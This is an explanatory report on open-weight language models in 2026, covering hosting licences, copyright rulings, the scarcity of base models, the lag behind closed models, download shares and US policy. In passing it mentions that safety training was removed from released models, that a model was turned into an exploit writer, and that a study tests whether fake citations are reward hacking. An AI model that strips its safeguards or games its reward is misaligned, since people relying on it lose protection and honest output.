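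The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which the South Korean phone company SK Telecom publishes for developers, interprets the clause as a check on large corporations. The clause prevented Meta's biggest competitors from putting a model Meta had paid for into their own apps. It also gave Meta bargaining power when the largest cloud companies wanted to host Llama 2. Smaller hosts were below the threshold and could sell access without paying.

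Meta also banned using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except ones derived from Llama 2. Without this clause, a rival could have used Llama 2 to write millions of training examples for its own base model. The clause was hard to enforce, because text that a model wrote looks like any other text once it is in a training set. In July 2024, Meta relaxed the rule with Llama 3.1, letting people train other models on the outputs as long as they put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they released.

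When it released Falcon-180B, its largest model, the Technology Innovation Institute stopped charging companies royalties for using its model in their own products. They needed permission, however, to offer it to others as a shared service for running or fine-tuning models. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* criticises the institute for calling the model "open access", a term from academic publishing, when its license terms fell short of open source.

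MosaicML and Mistral wanted as many people as possible to try their models, so they chose the Apache 2.0 license, which puts few restrictions on users. But MosaicML had to limit the chat version of MPT-7B to noncommercial use because it was fine-tuned partly on conversations with ChatGPT.

The strong Chinese models released later in 2023 also had license conditions. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users had to ask Alibaba for a license to use its largest Qwen models, and 01.AI at first required an application for any commercial use of Yi.

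### The licenses of 2026

Developers in 2026 either use a standard permissive license or add a condition aimed at hosts. The table covers some of the best-known models.

| Model | License | Who needs further permission | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 Flash | MIT | Nobody | Keep the notice |
| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Keep the notice |
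| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu's own | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion a year | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | "Built with Muse" label, list of banned uses |
| Ergo | Amazon's own | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | List of banned uses |

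#### The $20 million threshold

Moonshot tightened its license terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Willison (2026) quotes both licenses in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license, with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2". A year later, it required any company that sells access to models, and whose group has earned more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, to make a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose. Commercial use seems to include the company's own internal tools.

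The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, even if little of it comes from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls $20 million "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already earns more. In practice, nearly every host has to deal with Moonshot.

Kimi K3's size makes the clause more effective. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Outlook Business cites analysts who expect few users to run it on their own hardware because of the cost, so most people who want K3 have to pay a host for access. A similar clause would earn very little on a model that people could run on a laptop.

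Hosts are also the easiest group to police. There are only a few dozen large ones, they advertise which models they sell, and their customers and auditors care whether they honour contracts. A developer would struggle to learn that a bank had broken a rule on its own servers, or that a startup had trained on a model's outputs. Lambert says that conditions about displaying a model's name "largely have never stuck". Ease of enforcement is probably a big reason hosting clauses have spread.

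Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted as much as 30% of their revenue from K3. Moonshot had not reached a deal with any of the three, but it had with smaller hosts, including the Chinese company Chinasoft International.

A host that hands over 30% of its revenue keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so it has to charge at least $1.43 for every dollar the model costs to run. Moonshot pays no such fee on its own service, so a host with the same running costs can't undercut it. When the weights came out, Willison found seven companies selling K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices may be due to the license or to the chip shortage.

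#### Meta's and Amazon's versions

Meta says the license for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The $20 million threshold applies to companies that sell inference. Seven platforms offered the model on its release day, and the larger ones presumably signed agreements beforehand.

Amazon's terms for Ergo are similar to Moonshot's. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that hosts above the threshold need an agreement with Amazon before offering the model. The clause mainly prevents Microsoft and Google from selling Ergo on their own machines.

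According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the license, a company that uses Ergo for a support chat in its own software is unaffected. Amazon doesn't require credit. Unlike Meta's 2023 license, Amazon's has no rule on whether people may train other models on Ergo's outputs. It bans people from deliberately removing the model's safeguards. Altered versions were circulating on Hugging Face within a day of the release.

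The hosting clause can affect customers who don't want to compete with Amazon. In Frankfurt and Zurich, Amazon offers Ergo only through a system that may send requests to data centres anywhere in the world. A European company that must keep its data in the EU could run Ergo itself, but the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s. The company could also use a European host, but a host that earns more than $20 million a year needs Amazon's permission to sell access to Ergo.

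A company that hosts a model can add its own restrictions. Databricks forbids its customers from using the Kimi models it hosts, or their outputs, to build competing models. So someone who rents a model can have different rights from someone who downloads the same weights.

#### Zhipu's security review

Zhipu's condition on GLM-5.3 affects far fewer companies. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that a host whose group earns more than $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review before any commercial use, and that Zhipu alone decides what the review involves. Companies that build the model into particular features of their own products are exempt, and so are services that only pass requests on to other hosts. noze concludes that the license works like the MIT license for anyone smaller than the largest cloud companies.

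*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking abilities, so its security concern was real. But a review that covers only hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue is an odd way to address that concern, because a small host with careless security is at least as likely to serve a hacker, and anyone can download the weights. Whatever the motive, the clause benefits Zhipu commercially by giving it a say over the few companies that could take most of its hosting business.

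#### Google's move the other way

Google released the first three generations of Gemma under terms that banned certain uses and let Google restrict use of the model remotely. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google probably gave up little, because it had no practical way to restrict a copy on someone else's computer. Under the old terms, company lawyers still had to consider the remote restriction clause, and a cautious company could instead choose gpt-oss or a strong Qwen model, which were already available under Apache 2.0.

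Meta uses both approaches. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* notes that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, while the much larger Muse Spark Open has the $20 million threshold. People can run the smaller model themselves, so Meta would collect little from companies that host it.

### Should hosts have to share their revenue?

The case for revenue sharing is that a hosting clause recovers part of the pretraining cost from companies that profit directly from the model, without charging researchers, small companies or most large ones. It could also persuade a developer to publish a model it would otherwise keep closed. Outsiders get far more from a Kimi K3 that requires a deal for hosting than they would from a closed one.

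The revenue may still be small. If hosts charged $1 per million tokens and passed on 30%, they would have to sell about 56 trillion tokens for the lab to receive $16.7 million, the cost of Ai2's compute for Olmo 3. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), co-host Florian Brand says revenue-sharing licenses are becoming more common. Lambert says it is crucial to learn from the labs whether these licenses make them money, because that will decide whether the licenses last.

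Permissive terms give companies more certainty. A company can build a product on an MIT-licensed model without asking what counts as hosting, whether a sister company's revenue matters, or what the model's developer might charge once the product succeeds. Many companies do something between using a model and hosting it, such as selling software that lets customers send the model their own prompts. Under a license that restricts hosting, each must decide whether a clause written for cloud companies also covers it. Anyone who builds on a fine-tuned version faces the same uncertainty, because the original terms still apply.

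Permissive licenses also let hosts compete on price, which helps developers that gain from wide use. According to the South China Morning Post, Zhipu's shares rose sharply after it announced in June 2026 that it would release GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. It's hard to know how much the license mattered, because Zhipu was also launching a coding subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans, and Anthropic had just suspended its two best models under a US government order.

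A hosting clause looks reasonable for a startup whose only product is its model, provided the clause defines hosting narrowly and sets the fee in advance. An open-ended requirement to get permission is harder to defend, because a company can't plan around a price the developer hasn't named. None of the clauses in the table states a price. Amazon needs its clause least. It can earn back Ergo's cost from chips and cloud services, so the threshold mostly protects its cloud business from competitors.

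### Copyright in the training data

A developer's license does not protect it from claims by people whose text it used. Copyright gives authors control over copying, and a developer copies their work when it collects text and again when it trains on it. Publishing the dataset also gives a copy to everyone who downloads it, which is the easiest of these acts for a court to recognise as infringement. Weights are numbers shaped by the training text, so their legal status is much less clear. This gives developers a strong reason to publish weights and keep the data private.

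American developers rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new that doesn't replace the original. Three trial-court rulings from 2025, which don't bind other judges, show how much the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence. Ross had copied legal summaries to build a search tool that competed with the company that owned them.
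- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown little evidence that Llama harmed sales of their books. He warned that other developers could lose if authors proved that AI-written text was flooding their market.

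*Kadrey* matters most for open models because it was about the LLaMA family. In November 2023, Chhabria dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing adaptation of the books. If he had accepted it, everyone who shared a copy of the weights might have been infringing too. In 2025 he left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books, because the file-sharing software Meta used to download them can upload pieces to other people while downloading.

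Under these rulings, the source of the text matters at least as much as the training. Anthropic's settlement was about 90 times what Ai2 spent on compute for Olmo 3, so a similar claim would put most small developers out of business. The risk of such a claim also gives developers another reason to be as vague about their data as Meta became with Llama 2.

Open weights carry some extra risk because models memorise parts of their training data. In 2025, researchers led by A. Feder Cooper gave models 50 tokens from a book and used the open weights to calculate the probability that each model would reproduce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. The owner of a closed model can block such outputs, and outsiders can't easily measure how much the model has memorised. Amazon bans people from using Ergo to reconstruct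 the model's training data, possibly to limit this risk.

Developers also have a commercial reason to hide their data, because a rival with the full recipe could skip many of the experiments. Either motive leads them to release weights with only a vague paragraph about the data, so outsiders usually can't tell which one mattered more.

Even developers who share everything have run into copyright problems. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the Pile, which included the same collection of pirated books that Meta used. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had the collection taken offline, so anyone trying to repeat Pythia's training exactly can no longer get the data from its original host.

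Some groups have tried to train on text they can safely pass on. The Swiss team behind Apertus left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including copies saved before the owners asked. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or under an open license. They used it to train two base models with 7 billion parameters, which performed about as well as the LLaMA and Llama 2 models of the same size. But eight terabytes is only about two trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion.

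## Are good base models still hard to find?

In 2023 nobody could download a base model near GPT-4's level, but now anyone with enough storage can. In 2026 DeepSeek published the base versions of both its V4 models under the MIT license. The larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, scores 90.1% on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and solves 76.8% of the HumanEval programming problems, where GPT-4 solved 67%. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which by the formula 6*ND* took almost three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run would cost about $15 million.

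But GPT-4 is a low standard at the end of 2026. Whether a free model is good enough depends on what people can buy instead. Several companies that publish weights also don't release the base version.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka compared the day the weights came out with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

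| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no steady trend over two and a half years.

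These figures count the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. They don't predict how long open developers will take to match today's best model. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody will know the lag for a score of 368 until an open model reaches that score.

Mozilla got a similar result from a different kind of test. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models and found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months later. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long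 as the best open model can.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The average gap between open and closed models on the index is eight points, or about four months. On 1 September 2026 the gap was five points.

Mozilla's trends also imply that open models are catching up, because their horizons doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 of a doubling each month and catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because it extends both trends well past their data, and because Mozilla's closed reference model, Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours, is several generations old.

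#### What the measurements leave out

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave early access only to a small group of trusted organisations. The true gap is therefore longer than the measured one, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate.

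Results also differ widely between tasks, which a single average doesn't show. Amazon tested Ergo alongside open and closed models, and the table gives four of the results as percentages. GPT-5.5 is an older closed model.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
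| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model Amazon tried on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best closed model succeeded more than three times as often as the best open one, Ergo. Ergo still did better than GPT-5.5 on that test, so open models may be no further behind in time there than on other tests. Closed models improved so much in that time that a model one generation behind now fails most of the tasks. Because Amazon wrote the test, Ergo's lead over other open models deserves some suspicion, but Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of its closed competitors.

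Mozilla found other areas where closed models lead. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 scored 92 points above Kimi K3 on the Elo scale used in chess, which means judges would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. When asked to find several pieces of information in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Kimi K3 came first in a public contest for building websites.

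Few people have the hardware to run the open models that are three months behind the frontier. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

### Weights without a base model

The comparisons above are between post-trained models. Someone who wants a base model has fewer choices.

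| Model | Developer | Released | Base version published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | April 2025 | Yes for small sizes, no for the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2025 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (China) | July 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | No |
| Apertus | Public consortium (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Yes, with data and code |
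| Olmo 3 | Ai2 (US) | November 2025 | Yes, with data and code |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia (US) | December 2025 | Yes, with much of the data |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek (China) | 2026 | Yes |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines (US) | July 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | October 2026 | No |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | None announced |

The Kimi and GLM rows describe models from 2025. It is less clear whether Moonshot and Zhipu have published base versions of the much stronger successors, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

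The companies in the "no" rows all sell access to AI models or tools for customising them. The American organisations that did publish a base model, Nvidia and Ai2, don't depend on those sales. Arcee AI, which made Trinity Large, is an exception among American startups.

#### Why developers hold it back

Developers rarely explain this choice, and safety is the closest they come to giving a reason. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, which a base version would lack. Meta also says the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

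Thinking Machines has written the most detailed argument for caution. The startup wants to release powerful models in stages, first to a few vetted users, then to the public under monitoring, and finally as downloadable weights, but only if evidence from the earlier stages supports it. It offers fine-tuning through Tinker, its paid service, as an intermediate stage, because it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access. This argument is about releasing weights in general, and Thinking Machines doesn't explain why a company that has already published a post-trained model should keep the base version private.

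Thinking Machines' own tests suggest that safety is a weak reason to withhold Inkling's base models. The company fine-tuned both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned models were no more dangerous than open models that people could already download. Publishing the base models, which never learned to refuse, would therefore probably also add little risk.

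Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists four files, a full-precision and a compressed copy of each model, and none is a base model. Shortly after the launch, a user asked on the download page, Thinking Machines' *Inkling*, whether the company would release the base weights. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company calls Inkling a good "base for customization", but "base" here means a post-trained model that customers can adapt further.

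Competition and copyright may matter more than safety in decisions to withhold base models. A rival lab could build its own product more easily on a base model than on one that another company has already trained to behave in a particular way. A base model may also be more likely to recite text it has memorised, which would help anyone looking for evidence of copying. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has given these as reasons.

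#### Does the missing version matter?

A shortage of good base models hardly matters to a company that wants a support chatbot. Fine-tuning a post-trained model is usually easier, because the model already follows instructions. People can also undo some of the post-training. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris briefly trained OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model further on ordinary web text, and it went back to continuing text like a base model. This changed the model's behaviour but did not recover its original base weights.

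Researchers who study post-training need actual base models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models more likely to invent references. This required comparing each model with its earlier versions, from the base model through instruction fine-tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning. Those earlier versions aren't available for closed models. In November 2026, the study used two families of base models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Newer base models existed, but the researchers needed a published version from every stage, which few developers provide.

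New base models of a manageable size are also hard to find. According to Interconnects, models that are easy to fine-tune have been an underserved niche since Meta's Llama declined and Alibaba began withholding some Qwen base models. It recommends the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, worked at Ai2, which develops Olmo. But the table supports the complaint, since DeepSeek's smaller V4 base model has 284 billion parameters and takes up roughly 284 gigabytes.

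*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Of the 60 models in the six classes that cover at least a billion parameters, only six are base models, five from Meta and one from Mistral, and all six came out in 2024 or earlier. This is partly because older models have had longer to collect downloads and most users want a model that is ready to use. Still, no base model from 2025 or 2026 has become a common starting point the way Llama's did.

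Developers also disclose less about the base models they do publish. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 base-model releases from 17 families on 24 questions about pretraining, such as where the text came from and how much compute the run took. For the 27 open-weight releases, developers answered an average of 5.2 questions and never more than 10. For the 14 releases that came with substantial data and code, they answered an average of 16.1.

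Newer models often scored lower than older ones. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 with Llama 2, then rose to 8 with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases and counted 38 answers lost and 28 gained. They used ChatGPT to find the evidence, then checked every score themselves. A low score means that the documents didn't answer the questions fully, and a partial answer could still score zero. Still, a team that downloads a 2026 base model will usually know less about its training than a team that downloaded LLaMA in 2023.

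### Who supplies open models

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models to see which ones people use. Between November 2023 and March 2026, these models had about two billion downloads from Hugging Face, excluding suspicious spikes.

| Measure | Share or number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Chinese models | 1.15 billion | To March 2026 |
| Downloads of American models | 723 million | To March 2026 |
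| Downloads of European models | 163 million | To March 2026 |
| Downloads of Qwen alone | 942 million | To March 2026 |
| Qwen's share of newly derived models | 69% | February 2026 |
| Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 72.7% | January 2026 |

Qwen alone accounts for nearly half of all downloads, and most new adaptations start from it. American models led until the summer of 2025.

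The supply has been concentrated from the start, but the leader keeps changing. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on Mistral's models. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Lambert described the same pattern in 2023, when each strong new base model drew people away from the last one.

The leaders also differ by size, though Chinese developers lead among both small and very large models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all downloads, and Qwen has 44% of those. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters.

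These counts are rough. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including automatic software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a year counts as one download. Companies in China can use ModelScope, a site Lambert and Brand don't track. The derivative counts rely on uploaders naming the parent model, and spam still distorted the figures for June 2024. Lambert and Brand argue that other measures show the same trends, and the OpenRouter figures also show China in the lead.

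Strong American open models attract many downloads. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size, counted the same number of days after release. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 11 times as many after 60 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the benchmark. The scarcity of American models in the download totals probably reflects how few strong ones developers released more than it reflects weak demand.

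Later data from Mozilla also shows heavy use of Chinese models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests of any developer for 51 weeks.

*Project Greenhouse*, a 2026 paper on building fully open AI search tools, warns organisations against depending on other people's releases, because a developer might keep its next model private or choose stricter terms. Its customers could keep fine-tuning the old weights, but without the data and training recipe they couldn't rebuild the model with a different design or mixture of text, a situation the paper calls a "dead end". The worry is reasonable when so many adaptations start from one company's models, and Alibaba has already stopped publishing some of its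 base models.

### How big is the market for running them?

Most evidence on paid use comes from companies that route or host requests. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of token traffic through the cloud company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That is well above the share Databricks measured in November. Each company can measure only its own customers' use, and many businesses buy closed models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so these figures are weak evidence about the whole market.

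In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But developers who used open models were 12 percentage points less likely to have them running in a finished product. Their most common complaints were the cost of hardware and worries about security or privacy.

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, tries to estimate the size of the whole market and calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Hugging Face's platform data is noisy, startups choose which figures to announce, and public tests of model quality are imperfect. The largest cloud companies probably run a lot of open models, but Lambert hasn't seen them publish separate figures for that use.

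Lambert therefore follows three startups that depend on hosting open models, Baseten, Fireworks and Together, and finds that the number of tokens they process has grown almost exponentially. In early November, Fireworks announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for customers who had customised a model, and that this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion.

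Revenue is hard to estimate from token counts. Selling 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in $14.6 billion a year at an average price of $1 per million tokens, but only $1.5 billion at ten cents. The real average depends on which models customers choose and how much of the traffic is repeated input, which hosts often sell at a steep discount. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output token prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, the first rise in list prices for a major open model. Higher prices could help hosts earn money even if growth slows, but they also narrow the cost advantage that brought customers to open models.

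### What governments could cut off

#### The American debate over a ban

Mozilla reports that American officials debated banning open-weight models and decided against it in the six weeks before its September 2026 edition. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) collects several essays from the dispute. In June, Lambert and Kevin Xu argued that a ban would be a mistake because open models support education, innovation and competition. The same month, Florian Brand argued that people already regularly bypass the safeguards on closed models and cause real harm, while the dangers specific to open models remained hypothetical.

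Lambert was more pessimistic by July, in an essay titled *6 months to live for open models*. The government had begun to oversee AI through vague, informal demands, and Lambert expected this to lead soon to a clash over the most capable open models, and perhaps a ban. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials worried about a particular ability would have to act before a model's release.

The evidence of danger has become more concrete since Brand wrote. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page features a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their code, so an attacker who reads a fix can learn what the flaw was. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so an attacker abroad could run the model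 even if the United States banned it. A ban now would mainly stop American companies from hosting or using it, including those that want to find flaws in their own software.

A narrower ban on Chinese models would still remove most of the open models that people use. It could also weaken American ones. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An American startup that lost access to Chinese models would have to find another source for such data.

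#### Chips that Chinese labs rent abroad

A new US rule on AI chips is the decision most likely to reduce the supply of good base models. American export controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres in other countries. The new rule began to close this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

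The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argued on 24 November that the rule would slow China's AI. Neither prediction can be checked yet. The government may grant some licenses, and a company facing new restrictions has reason to stress the damage.

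Raschka's measure can be used to estimate the effect of slower releases. Suppose Moonshot kept launching models 64 days behind the closed frontier, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody else published a better open model in between. The lag would grow to roughly eight months before each new model if releases were about six months apart, and to about 14 months if they were a year apart. Other Chinese labs could release better models in some of those gaps, but the rule applies to them too.

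If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, base models would be affected more than open models in general. The largest base models in the table above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2, are both Chinese and have at least a trillion parameters each. The nearest recent American equivalent, Trinity Large, has 400 billion. The best remaining open-weight model would be Amazon's Ergo, which is 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for the best one now. Amazon hasn't announced a base version of Ergo.
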